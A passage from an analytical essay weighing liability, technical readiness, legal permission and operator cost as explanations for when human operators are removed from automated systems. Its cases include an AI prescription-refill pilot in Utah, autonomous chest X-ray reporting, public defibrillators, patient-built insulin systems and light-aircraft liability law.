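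Doctors were still checking every decision about seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review them agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctors considered 31% of the program's decisions not to renew too cautious. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, so Utah has ordered an independent check.

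A second company, Legion Health, has a similar agreement for psychiatric medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's program to agree with doctors more than 98% of the time before the doctors stop checking in advance, and more than 99% before they move to random samples. Doctronic's early results would not have met the 98% standard.

Doctronic said it had insurance from the start, but doctors still checked the renewals. The company had not yet proved that the program was safe enough for the state to let them withdraw. This is evidence that permission and readiness mattered more than liability, although Doctronic might never have launched the service without the insurance. The company also pays these doctors, so removing them would probably shift little liability.

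Federal permission is less clear. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Doctronic's executives would not tell a reporter whether they had asked for its permission (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). Other companies are following anyway. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by four companies and reports that two of the state's large health systems have joined.

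### Chest X-rays and no-fault compensation abroad

In some countries, a public fund or compulsory insurance scheme compensates injured patients without requiring them to prove negligence, usually if better care could have avoided the injury. A doctor's signature protects a hospital less under such a scheme, so if liability is why hospitals keep doctors involved in diagnosis, we would expect these countries to have removed them sooner.

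Lithuania, which introduced a no-fault scheme in 2020, seems to fit. The Lithuanian company Oxipit makes ChestLink, which received European certification in March 2022. The program reports on chest X-rays by itself when it is highly confident that they are normal, and leaves the rest to radiologists. The consultancy Hardian Health prefers to call this partial autonomy in *Autonomous Radiology AI*. In a British test described in AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, doctors had judged 37,048 of 82,761 chest X-rays normal, so even a perfect program of this kind would have left more than half to them.

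Oxipit introduces the program in stages, much as Waymo did with its cars. According to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, the company first runs the program on a hospital's old images to see how many it could handle. Staff then check the program's reports on new patients before it reports alone.

The Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania uses ChestLink for routine check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. The clinic takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year. The announcement doesn't specify whether the program has reached the last stage there, or whether Oxipit would reimburse the clinic for an error. The patient could probably claim under the national scheme either way. But Oxipit may simply have found its first customers at home, and healthy people at a check-up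 are the easiest patients to start with.

Other countries don't show a consistent pattern:

| Place | Must patients prove fault? | Task | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scotland | Yes | Diabetic eye photographs that software finds clear | None since the early 2010s |
| England | Yes | Mammograms | Two, outside trials |
| Copenhagen region | No | Mammograms that software rates low-risk | One since 2021 |
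| Kaunas, Lithuania | No | Chest X-rays that software finds normal | None, if the program works alone |
| New Zealand | No | Most scans | At least one |

Denmark removed the second reader of many mammograms before England did, which fits the liability explanation. But England's health service pays for its readers' mistakes whether one or two of them read each mammogram, and a shortage of radiologists gave Copenhagen a strong reason to use fewer of them.

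Scotland removed readers first, even though its patients have to prove negligence. Its health service pays for a missed case whether a person or a program read the photograph, so removing the reader shifted almost no liability. The task was also easy: filtering out photographs that show no disease, in a programme that retests patients regularly. Radiologists still read chest X-rays for the same health service under the same compensation rules, so the difficulty of the task and the rules on who may read an X-ray explain the difference better than liability does.

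New Zealand is harder to reconcile with the claim. Since 1974 it has compensated injured people from a public fund and barred most lawsuits over those injuries, including suits against manufacturers. A company whose software misread scans there would owe patients very little, but New Zealand's hospitals still employ radiologists to read them. The country is a small market, though, so makers may seek approval in larger ones first.

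## Defibrillators, insulin pumps and light aircraft: the same machine under different liability

Comparisons between countries or companies rarely isolate the effect of liability, because the machines, tasks and permits usually differ too. Defibrillators, insulin pumps, light aircraft and medical implants offer closer comparisons, because each technology stayed roughly the same while a law or a wave of lawsuits changed who would pay for harm, or while users took on the risk themselves.

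### Defibrillators that decide when to shock

An automated external defibrillator (AED) treats people whose hearts have suddenly stopped pumping. A common cause is ventricular fibrillation, in which electrical signals spread chaotically through the heart muscle. The user sticks two pads to the patient's chest, and the device analyses the electrical signal from them. If a shock would help, it tells the user to press a button, as *Radiated radiofrequency immunity testing of automated external defibrillators* explains. If not, the device won't give one.

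Doctors and ambulance crews with older defibrillators had to read the heart's rhythm themselves. The user of an automated external defibrillator (AED) can't check the diagnosis and doesn't need to. American law defines an AED as a device that can determine "without intervention by the user" whether to shock (House Committee on Commerce, *Cardiac Arrest Survival Act of 2000*, 2000). AEDs removed the need for a trained operator, but someone still has to fetch the device, attach the pads, keep other people clear and, on most models, press the button.

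Modern AEDs rarely recommend a shock by mistake. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) covers 285 patients whom Paris fire crews treated with one model. The device detected 657 of 692 episodes of ventricular fibrillation (94.9%) and wrongly advised a shock in 10 of 1,720 analyses of other rhythms. Some of the researchers work for the device's maker, and the users were professionals.

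### How immunity reached bystanders

AEDs appeared in the early 1980s and were at first limited to clinical settings, according to *Racial and Geographic Disparities in Automated External Defibrillator Use During EMS Encounters*. In the mid-1990s, American states began to pass laws that protected AED users from lawsuits (Lazar, *State CPR education requirements for schools*). Some protected only trained users. Alaska's 1998 law, for example, required the user to have taken an approved course and to call the emergency services, according to Medtronic Physio-Control's *AED Legislation Summary* (2001).

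The federal Cardiac Arrest Survival Act of November 2000 went further. It protects anyone who uses an AED in what looks like an emergency, trained or not, unless they are grossly negligent or worse. It also protects whoever acquired the device, if they maintain it, tell the local emergency services where it is and train the employees they expect to use it. The act does not protect hospitals, or doctors and nurses at work. It applies only where a state has no immunity of its own for the same group of people.

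The break-even model suggests that immunity could matter a lot here. A mine saves a lot in wages by removing its truck drivers, but a shopping centre earns almost nothing from an AED on its wall. Even a small fear of being sued could therefore outweigh the benefit to the owner, who usually risks little by not buying one. Richard Lazar, a lawyer, told Congress in 2000 that this fear was a major reason why AEDs were not widespread, even though court records didn't justify it.

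By June 2017 every state had some form of immunity, but the states varied in whom they protected. CDC's *Public Access Defibrillation (PAD) State Law Fact Sheet*, from the federal public health agency, counts the District of Columbia as a state:

| Protected group | States, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Trained users | 51 |
| Untrained users | 48 |
| People who teach AED use | 37 |
| Owners and managers of the site | 30 |
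| Those who acquire an AED voluntarily | 19 |
| Those whom the law requires to have one | 18 |

Untrained users therefore had much wider protection under state law than the organisations that decide whether to buy an AED. Gilchrist, Schieb and colleagues (2012), in *A Summary of Public Access Defibrillation Laws, United States, 2010*, had already warned that weak protection for buyers might discourage organisations from buying AEDs. Olson, an Alaskan state senator, made the same argument for extending his state's law to building owners in *SB 160, Civil Liability for Defibrillator Use*. He said that AEDs were not readily available because the existing law protected only users.

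### Whether lay users were ready

The main trial of lay users ran from July 2000, a few months before the federal act, to 2003. *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Public Access Defibrillation Trial Investigators, 2004) reports that the trial recruited more than 19,000 volunteers at 993 sites in the United States and Canada, such as shopping centres and apartment complexes. Volunteers at half the sites, chosen at random, learned only cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), while those at the other half also learned to use an AED and had one on site.

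Thirty of 128 cardiac arrest patients survived to leave hospital at the sites with AEDs, compared with 15 of 107 at the other sites. The difference was statistically significant, but with so few survivors the true benefit could have been anywhere from 7% more survivors to almost four times as many. No volunteer gave an inappropriate shock. The most common problems were distress among the volunteers and stolen AEDs.

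These volunteers had training and refresher courses, so the trial doesn't prove that untrained passers-by would do as well, but it is good evidence that operators no longer needed medical expertise. Congress had extended immunity to untrained users almost four years before the results came out, though it had earlier evidence. A fire department's training coordinator testified in 2000 that survival in Las Vegas casinos had risen from less than 10% to 57% after they got AEDs and trained their staff.

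### Whether immunity increased AED use

Surveys suggest that fear of lawsuits deters some people from using defibrillators. *An assessment of public attitudes toward automated external defibrillators* surveyed 359 people in a shopping mall and found that 38% worried about legal liability and 57% about using the machine incorrectly. The share who said they would probably use an AED on a stranger rose from 71% to 84% after they heard about the federal act. But people often overestimate what they would do in an emergency, and the question itself may have prompted a more helpful answer.

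Organisations mention liability about as often as cost as a reason for not getting an automated external defibrillator (AED). Medical Xpress (2017) describes a study in which 37% of respondents gave legal concerns as a reason and 32% gave cost.

Evidence about what people did is much weaker. CDC's *What Evidence Supports State Laws to Enhance Public Access Defibrillation?* (2018) reviewed 52 publications, found no research studies of immunity laws and no data on their effect on health, and rated the evidence for their impact as weak. Congress had earlier said only that limiting liability "may encourage" AED use, in findings reprinted in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*.

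Bystander use of AEDs varies across Europe as the claim predicts, but liability may not be the only reason. According to *The Automated External Defibrillator*, a survey of European practice, bystanders use AEDs in 2.4% to 5% of cardiac arrests in countries that require a certificate, and in about 15% to 20% in countries where anyone may use one and a Good Samaritan law protects them. Because the second group of countries gives people both permission and immunity, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. *Survival After Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Before and After Legislation for Bystander CPR* found much more AED use in one city after a new law, but without a comparison city, we can't tell how much of the increase was due to the law.

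Much else changed in the United States at about the same time. In 2000 buyers still needed a prescription for an AED, and the FDA first allowed over-the-counter sales of a home model in 2004. Devices became easier to use, and the federal government paid for AEDs and training through grants set out in the U.S. Code's *Public access defibrillation demonstration projects*. Many states also began to require AEDs in schools and gyms.

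Availability and immunity together have not made AED use common. Bystanders used one in only 10.8% of cardiac arrests in public places, according to a 2018 study cited in the CDC's fact sheet. A 2024 UT Southwestern study found that state laws requiring AEDs at recreational facilities had not increased their use there. Many people don't know where the nearest AED is or doubt that they could use it, and immunity doesn't help with either problem.

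AEDs still give the claim some support. Lawmakers removed a liability they thought was keeping a safe machine from untrained users, and AEDs then became more common. But nobody has measured how much of the increase was due to immunity.

### Patients who automated their own insulin

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Many wear a pump that delivers insulin under the skin and a sensor that measures their glucose every few minutes. Until the 2010s, the patient was the operator, who had to read the sensor and decide on the dose. Too much insulin can make a patient unconscious or kill them within hours.

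In December 2013 Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and Scott Leibrand connected her glucose sensor and insulin pump to a small computer that adjusted her insulin automatically. They used an old Medtronic pump with a security flaw that let other devices control it by radio. In 2015 they published their design as OpenAPS, and other patients developed similar systems, including an iPhone app called Loop.

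These projects gave away code and instructions instead of selling a device. Each patient built their own system and accepted the risk of using it. In the break-even model, such a patient decides whether to automate and bears nearly all the harm either way, so automating shifts almost no liability. The patient only has to judge whether the system is safer and how much trouble it saves.

A manufacturer has to consider other people's injuries too. If liability delays automation, commercial systems should therefore have arrived later or left more decisions to the user, and both happened:

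| Date | Patients' projects | Commercial systems in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | Lewis and Leibrand's system starts to adjust insulin automatically | – |
| February 2015 | OpenAPS design published | – |
| September 2016 | – | FDA approves Medtronic's MiniMed 670G |
| 2017 | OpenAPS can give small extra doses automatically | 670G goes on sale |
| December 2019 | – | FDA authorises Tandem's Control-IQ, which gives some correction doses automatically |
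| January 2023 | – | FDA clears Tidepool Loop, which came from the patients' Loop project |

The 670G adjusted the background supply of insulin by itself, but users had to count the carbohydrates in each meal, approve the dose for it, confirm any extra dose for high glucose and calibrate the sensor with finger-prick tests. Most patients who built their own systems also entered their meals, though some stopped once their software could give extra doses.

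#### How well the patients' systems worked

The best evidence comes from CREATE, a randomised trial in New Zealand with results published in 2022. It assigned 97 children and adults to either a patient-developed system or an ordinary pump and sensor. Over 24 weeks, the share of time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% in the group using the patient-developed system and fell from 58% to 54% in the other group. No one in either group had severe low blood sugar.

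The study behind the 670G's approval followed 124 people for three months, and their time in range rose from 67% to 72%. It had no control group, and its participants were different from those using the patients' software, so the results don't show which system was better. They suggest that both systems belonged to the same generation of technology.

CREATE came nearly nine years after Lewis began using her system, so early users had much less evidence. In 2019 the FDA warned patients about unauthorised systems after a patient using one received repeated insulin overdoses because of false glucose readings and needed medical treatment.

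#### Liability or permission

Commercial systems arrived about three years after the first patient-built one, but the need for FDA approval could explain the delay just as well as liability. A patient may build a device for personal use without approval, but a company needs it to sell one and has to run trials to get it. A company also has to be sure its system is safe for thousands of strangers, many of them less attentive than a patient who wrote the software.

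American medical device law helps separate the effect of liability from that of technical readiness. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that patients mostly can't sue under state law over the design of a device that has passed the FDA's strictest review. The 670G had passed that review, so its maker had unusually good protection, but users still had to confirm correction doses. Control-IQ went through a different review, which gives less certain protection, yet it delivered some of these doses automatically. If liability decided when users could stop confirming doses, we would expect the opposite. But Tandem also had three more years to improve the technology and learn from others' experience.

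The history of Tidepool Loop also favours regulatory permission as the explanation. Tidepool, a non-profit, applied to the FDA in 2020 with data from a study of people already using the patients' version. The FDA cleared the software two years later, and no new law had protected Tidepool from lawsuits in the meantime. The software still needed a compatible pump, and it reached the market in 2025 in one called the twiist.

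Insulin pumps therefore show that people who bear the risk themselves may automate earlier than a company would, though the company may have waited for reasons other than liability.

### Light aircraft after 1994

Among these cases, the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 provides the best-designed test of a liability rule, but the test is of the rule's effect on safety, not on the removal of operators. Before the act, an injured person could sue the maker of a small aircraft over a defect no matter how old the aircraft was. The act ended most such claims once an aircraft with fewer than 20 seats was 18 years old. Owners and pilots of these older aircraft then bore more of the cost of a crash.

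A change in liability usually affects both a product's design and its users' behaviour. Here the manufacturer had designed the aircraft at least 18 years earlier, so any sudden change in accidents had to come from owners and pilots. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this to estimate the effect of liability. They followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003 and controlled for model, age and year of manufacture.

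They made the estimate in two ways:

- **The change in 1994.** Many aircraft lost their cover at once because they were already over 18. Their chance of an accident fell by about 11% relative to younger aircraft.
- **Eighteenth birthdays after 1994.** Other aircraft lost their cover one by one as they reached 18. Their chance of an accident fell by almost 12%.

As a check, Helland and Tabarrok pretended the act had passed in 1987 and found no effect. A narrower comparison of aircraft aged 17 and 19 suggested a statistically insignificant fall of about 15%. The version published in 2012 estimates the fall at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*.

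Owners seem to have flown less, and more cautiously. The share of aircraft in active use fell by about 5%, and the share of flying done at night fell by around two-thirds, though the data on flying cover only two years after the act. Part of the gain in safety therefore came from less flying.

The break-even model treats the accident risk with an operator as fixed, but these results suggest that operators take more care when they bear more of the loss. The effect is probably too small to change many decisions. In the example where the firm pays a fifth of the cost, the most it would pay each year to keep the operator would rise from $3,000 to $3,220 if the risk were 11% lower.

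#### What happened to production

The act was also meant to revive the industry. American manufacturers sold about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 but only 928 in 1994. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) report that liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and blame these expenses for a 90% fall in sales. As a result, people kept flying older aircraft, which Nelson and Drews estimate raised the accident rate by 25% to 35%.

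After the act, lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from as many as 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001, according to a government estimate that Helland and Tabarrok cite. Cessna began making small piston aircraft again. The production figures are weaker evidence than the accident figures because they have no comparison group. Recession, high interest rates and expensive fuel had also reduced sales in the early 1980s, and the economy was growing strongly when production recovered. Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022) discusses the continuing debate over how much lawsuits contributed to the decline.

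Manufacturers had good reason to fear old aircraft in particular, since an aircraft sold decades earlier brought in little money but could still get them sued. The lawsuits and the act affected whether companies built small aircraft and how people flew them, but neither led anyone to remove the pilot.

### Medical implants and their suppliers

Liability can also stop a product by driving away its suppliers. In the 1980s large chemical companies sold the plastics and silicone that smaller firms made into implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its product failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the raw material and had far more money. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants soon affected other suppliers, and several stopped selling to implant makers.

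*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares American patents for implants with those for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. It excludes jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products could have discouraged research directly. After the bankruptcy, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices.

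Demand for implants might have fallen after the scandals, so Galasso and Luo also compared American firms with foreign ones, which had better access to other suppliers. American firms' implant patenting still fell significantly. Product approvals fell similarly. But patenting of the materials did not fall, even at DuPont, because implants were only a small part of the suppliers' business.

In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from most liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered about four to five years later. This recovery fits Galasso and Luo's explanation, but they treat it as illustrative because other things could have caused it.

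These results concern innovation, and most implants have no operator to remove. The results are still relevant to the claim because the suppliers, much like a shopping centre with an AED, had little to gain from the product and a lot to lose in a lawsuit, so liability could decide whether they took part.

The effect on implants may also be unusual. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies, one of them their own, in which greater liability was associated with more innovation on average, probably because it encourages firms to develop safer products. Their later paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that after lawsuits over a type of medical device, both the sued firms and their competitors introduced fewer new products of that type. Other types of device were unaffected, and the firms did not patent less. If automated machines follow the same pattern, a lawsuit against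 one company could also delay the removal of operators at its competitors, even though their own liability had not changed.

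## The cases compared: how well each explanation predicts removal

A comparison across industries needs the same rules for every case. Each explanation gives a simple prediction about whether a firm will remove its operator:

- Liability: it will, unless removal would clearly raise its share of accident costs.
- Readiness: it will, if there is good evidence that the system is at least as safe alone.
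- Permission: it will, if the law allows it.
- Operator cost: it will, if it bears the cost of the operator's work.

The table applies these rules to 20 cases. It leaves out light aircraft and implants, where nobody removed an operator, and cases that closely resemble one already listed, such as other driverless metros.

| Operator | System ready? | Who pays, and does removal change it? | Removal legal? | Operator's cost to the decision-maker | Outcome | Explanations that fit |
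|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third crew member, United's 737s | Late 1960s, by accident rates | Airline; no change | Yes | Salary | Kept until at least 1981 | None |
| Second pilot, airliners | Not shown, by EASA's study | Airline; no change | No | Salary | Kept | Readiness, permission |
| Driver, Paris line 1 | About 2011, after conversion | Railway; little change | Yes | Salary | Removed 2011–12 | All four |
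| Driver, London Underground | No, by TfL's studies | Railway; little change | Only with an accepted safety case | Salary | Kept | Readiness, permission |
| Driver, Rio Tinto's ore trains | 2017–18, by supervised running | Owner; no change | Yes, from May 2018 | Salary | Removed 2018 | All four |
| Second crew member, US freight trains | Disputed | Railway; little change | Mostly not, since 2024 | Salary | Kept on most trains | Permission |
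| Driver, mine haul trucks | From 2008, by use in closed pits | Mine; little change | Yes | Several salaries per truck | Removed from 2008 | All four |
| Excavator operator, same mines | No product by 2024 | Mine; little change | Same rules as trucks | Salary | Kept | Readiness |
| Driver, private cars on most roads | Not shown | Driver's insurer and maker; maker's share rises | Rarely | Nothing | Kept | All four |
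| Driver, Mercedes in slow motorway traffic | 2021, by official approval | As above | Yes, in a few places | Nothing | Could look away from 2022; feature withdrawn 2026 | Each fits one of the two decisions |
| Safety driver, Waymo in Phoenix | 2020, by supervised miles | Company; little change | Yes | Salary | Removed 2020 | All four |
| Safety monitor, Tesla in Austin | Not shown | Company; little change | Yes | Salary | Removed 2026 | Liability, permission, cost |
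| Driver, Tesla near San Francisco | Not shown | Company; little change | No permit held | Salary | Kept | Readiness, permission |
| Eye specialist, US diabetic screening | 2017, by trial | Specialist's insurer, then maker; clinic protected | Yes, from 2018 | Nothing to the clinic | Not needed | Liability, readiness, permission |
| Radiologist, US hospitals | Not shown for most tasks | Radiologist's insurer, then hospital; hospital's share rises | Rarely | About $12 a reading | Kept | Liability, readiness, permission |
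| Radiologist, New Zealand | Not shown | Public fund; no change | Unclear | Salary | Kept | Readiness |
| Doctor, Utah prescription renewals | Not shown | Company; little change | Not yet | Salary | Kept | Readiness, permission |
| Trained user, public defibrillators | By 2004, by trial | Users and owners, until immunity laws | Yes | Nothing to the site owner | Not needed, though use is rare | Liability, readiness, permission |
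| Patient, home-built insulin systems | Not shown until a 2022 trial | Patient; no change | Yes | The patient's own effort | Automated from 2013 | Liability, permission, cost |
| Patient confirming doses, Medtronic 670G | Unclear | Patient; maker largely shielded | Unclear | Nothing | Kept | Cost |

### Where the explanations disagree

Five cases fit all four explanations, so they can't help us choose between them. One is the private car, where liability seemed most likely to matter. A carmaker would pay for more crashes if drivers could look away, but the other three explanations also give reasons to keep the driver. The software isn't ready for most roads, few places allow drivers to look away, and the driver works for free.

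None of the four explanations accounts for United's third crew member. Aloha flew the same aircraft with two people, and union contracts explain the difference. Crootof and colleagues call this a "warm body" role, in which a person stays in the system to protect a job.

Mercedes launched its Level 3 system and later withdrew it while the facts in the table stayed the same, so no explanation based on those facts alone can account for both decisions. Weak demand, which is not in the table, explains the withdrawal better.

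That leaves 13 cases on which the explanations disagree:

| Explanation | Fits | Doesn't fit | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Readiness | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Liability | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Operator cost | 3 | 10 | 0 |

Liability predicted the outcomes no better than guessing. Tossing a coin for each case would get five or fewer right about 29% of the time.

Operator cost was the worst predictor of removal because firms often keep paying operators they can't yet do without, even though wages give them a reason to automate. The rule also leaves out the price of automation. In London, conversion would have cost more than the saved wages, so a rule that compared the two would have predicted that case correctly.

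Permission and readiness have almost the same score, because they predict different outcomes in only three cases. The excavator case supports readiness, because excavators still have operators even though they come under the same rules as the driverless trucks beside them. Tesla's Austin taxis and the home-built insulin systems support permission, because people removed the operator where the law did not stop them, despite little evidence that the systems were ready.

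The permission explanation's score is also inflated. An organization that is content to keep its operators has no reason to apply for permission to remove them, so it may lack a permit because it decided to keep them. This could be true of both Transport for London and Tesla in California.

Changes over time are better evidence, because the machine stays roughly the same. Rio Tinto ran its first driverless delivery less than two months after it got permission. Cruise stopped its driverless rides in California when it lost permission, and a second pilot returned to some Cessna Citations for the same reason. Only the defibrillator laws changed liability in a comparable way, and nobody has measured how much those laws increased use.

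### The cases for and against liability

Eight of the 13 cases count against the broad claim about liability. In seven of them, removing the operator would have changed the decision-maker's share very little, but the operator stayed:

- the second pilot on airliners
- London's train drivers
- the second crew member on American freight trains
- excavator operators
- Tesla's drivers near San Francisco
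- the doctors who check prescriptions in Utah
- radiologists in New Zealand

The eighth is the Medtronic 670G insulin pump, which left users to confirm doses although the law largely shielded its maker.

Five cases support the liability explanation. American hospitals have kept radiologists, whose removal would expose the hospitals to more liability. Clinics began to screen for diabetic eye disease without a specialist after the maker of the screening software promised to cover the software's mistakes. Untrained people began to use defibrillators after lawmakers protected them from lawsuits. Tesla removed the safety monitors from its robotaxis in Austin, and patients automated their own insulin dosing. Both changes shifted little or no liability.

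The support for the liability explanation is weaker than the objections to it, because permission also fits all five cases. Mercedes's withdrawal of its Level 3 system is the only decision that fits liability but neither permission nor readiness, and it fits operator cost just as well.

### Operators outside the firm

The break-even model suggests a narrower claim: liability matters most where the operator is outside the firm and costs it little.

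The operator was an employee in 13 of the 20 cases. Employers removed the operator in five of these and kept the operator in eight, although liability barely changed in any of the 13. Something other than a change in liability must explain the difference, as the narrower claim predicts.

In the other seven cases, the operator was a customer, a patient, a bystander or an independent professional. Liability and permission each fit five of these cases, and readiness fits four. Liability therefore predicts removal much better outside the firm than inside it. But seven cases are very few, and one of the five that fit liability, the private car, fits every other explanation too.

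The 670G is the main exception, though it may not be serious. Medtronic may have kept the confirmation step because its software was not good enough to do without it, or because the company expected regulators to want it.

A good test of the narrower claim would need a machine that is already safe and legal without its operator, an operator outside the firm, and a new law that changes only who pays. Defibrillators come closest, but too much else changed at about the same time.

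### Whether legal history supports the coding

These results depend heavily on the entry "little change" for employees, which American case law mostly supports. In *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts*, Wein (1992) compared court cases in which a person or an unattended machine did similar work. According to Wein, when a machine takes over an employee's work, courts still look to the owner for liability. A firm that hires an independent contractor can often avoid paying for the contractor's negligence, but it loses this protection if it uses a machine instead. This loss of protection also supports the narrower claim.

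But some of Wein's cases show that removing an employee can lower or raise the employer's liability. A car park with attendants usually had a legal duty to look after the cars. Courts often treated an automated car park as renting out a space, which carried less responsibility. In a 1973 New York case, a thief apparently walked into an airport car park, took a ticket from the machine, and used it to drive someone else's car out. The court left the loss with the car's owner. A dissenting judge thought it would be ironic if a cost-saving machine reduced the operator's duty of care.

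By contrast, a federal appeals court in 1972 held an insurer to a notice sent by its computer. A driver whose policy had lapsed killed a pedestrian, then paid late and asked for the cover to be backdated. The computer sent a notice restoring the policy, even though an agent had reported the death. Wein thinks the insurer might not have been bound if a human agent had made a similar decision.

These disputes show that automation's effect on liability depends on legal details that don't fit in a one-line table entry. They concern property and contracts, though, so they don't show that the table is wrong about injuries.

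#### Laws that push operators out

Permission rules can favour machines too. Wein reports that in the 1970s Connecticut barred banks from opening on Sundays but let their cash machines run all week. Virginia did the reverse, allowing people but not vending machines to sell condoms.

Sometimes the law requires automation. Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, describes an American act of 1893 that made railways fit automatic couplers to freight cars because workers were being hurt coupling them by hand. One railway worker in 33 was injured in 1894, and one in 19 after the railways had complied. Jones blames lawmakers for ignoring how people would work with the new equipment, though busier railways or fuller reporting might also explain the rise. Injuries fell only after railways adopted broader safety programmes.

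Jones found that lawmakers in five areas of law, from railway couplers to automated phone calls, added or removed a person according to what the machine could do at the time. If this is typical, legal permission to remove an operator partly reflects technical readiness, or at least lawmakers' opinion of it. That would be one reason the two explanations fit so many of the same cases.

#### Who else a doctor protects

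In American radiology, the software's maker decides whether to seek approval for a program that works alone, but the table treats only the hospital as the decision-maker. *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* explains that a skilled professional who stands between a maker and a patient can break the chain of causation in a product liability case. A doctor's signature can therefore protect the maker as well as the hospital, which makes the liability explanation somewhat stronger for radiology than the table suggests.

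#### Blame instead of payment

The table records who pays, but an operator can also be useful as someone to blame. *Why blame humans?*, a University of Waterloo article, quotes Madeleine Elish's description of airline pilots as "largely totemic humans" whose central role is to take the blame.

If avoiding blame decided whether operators stayed, firms would keep nearly all of them. That prediction fits the eight cases in which employees stayed, but not Paris's trains, Rio Tinto's railway, the mines or Waymo's cars, where companies removed drivers they could have blamed.

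### Problems of inference

These 20 cases are not a random sample. They are well known, often because something dramatic happened, and some share a company or a regulator. Jones admits that her own cases may not reflect a general trend either. A firm that quietly decided against automating because its lawyers objected would leave no public record, so the table may understate the effect of liability.

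All 20 cases involve systems that can physically hurt someone. Where the harm is an unfair decision, other legal motives matter. Crootof and colleagues explain that courts have struck down some algorithmic decisions on procedural grounds, which gives American government agencies a reason to keep a person involved. They also report a legal motive for removing people. The National Security Agency limited human review of the material it collected, reasoning that a search by machine alone might not count as a search under the Constitution.

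#### Closed sites

In a mine or on a private railway, the driving is simple and one company pays for most accidents, so early automation there fits both the readiness and the liability explanations. Comparisons within a site, such as between excavators and haul trucks, are more useful. They favour readiness, though there are few of them.

#### Disputed dates of readiness

The readiness dates are based on different evidence: accident rates for airliners, a clinical trial for eye screening, and official approval for Mercedes. For haul trucks, the date is when mines began using them without drivers, so it is circular to say that mines removed drivers once the trucks were ready.

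Many studies also compare the machine with a person working alone, but the definition of readiness requires comparing it with the machine and its operator together. The two comparisons can give very different results, because a machine that outperforms most people can still do better with an operator. Jones recalls an online chess tournament in 2005 in which two amateurs using computers beat both a supercomputer and teams of grandmasters.

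The operator's contribution can also shrink over time. Jones draws on Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that people lose skills when they mostly watch a machine, and that the most reliable systems need the best-trained operators because failures are rare. A system could then become "ready" without improving if its operator got worse. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price 2025) cites growing evidence that doctors are poorly prepared to take final responsibility for what AI systems do. A study that assumes an alert, expert operator may therefore put the date of readiness too late.

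#### What insurance prices reveal

An insurer's price depends on how safe it thinks the machine is, so liability costs partly reflect readiness. Suppose an accident would do $1,000,000 of harm and the firm would have to pay for all of it. An insurer that puts the yearly risk of an accident at 0.5% would charge at least $5,000, while one that puts it at 2% would charge at least $20,000. If the higher premium led the firm to keep its operator, the underlying cause would be the insurer's doubts about the machine, even though the firm would seem to be worried about liability.

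The exclusions in American malpractice policies could have either cause. Insurers may expect large verdicts even against good software, or they may not trust the software. To separate the two, we would need an insurer that refused cover despite strong evidence of safety.

#### Firms that trust their machines

A company that trusts its system can more easily afford to accept liability. In the same example, a promise to pay for every accident costs $5,000 a year if the risk is 0.5%, but $500 if it is 0.05%. Makers of safer machines will therefore make such promises more often, and their customers will remove operators sooner. Promises and removals would occur together even if the promises did not cause the removals.

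The evidence from diabetic eye screening is weaker because the maker already had good trial results when it promised to pay. A liability rule imposed by lawmakers is better evidence, provided they didn't pass it because the technology had improved. This is the main reason the defibrillator laws matter more than Mercedes's or Volvo's promises.

### Operators who moved to a control room

In several cases that the table counts as removals, people still oversee the machines remotely. Staff in Perth monitor Rio Tinto's trains, controllers redirect haul trucks, and remote assistants advise Waymo's cars. The table records only whether a person is at the machine, so it overstates how much human oversight has disappeared.

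Whether an operator has been removed also depends on which tasks we count. Crootof and colleagues use the example of a lift. No attendant drives it any more, but the passenger still decides when to call it and where it goes.

The distinction between safety drivers and remote assistants matters for liability because remote assistants cost much less. A safety driver in every Waymo car would cost roughly $146,000 per car each year. At the same hourly wage, keeping about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars costs about $3,400 per car, slightly less than the roughly $4,000 in yearly claims each car would generate at human drivers' rates. A modest change in liability could therefore determine whether a company keeps its remote assistants, but it could hardly justify a safety driver.

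Waymo's assistants still work on the company's behalf, though, so removing them would probably shift little liability unless courts treated an assistant's mistake more leniently than a driver's, as Philip Koopman fears. In that case, keeping the assistants would be a cheap way for the company to limit its liability, even if they prevented few accidents.

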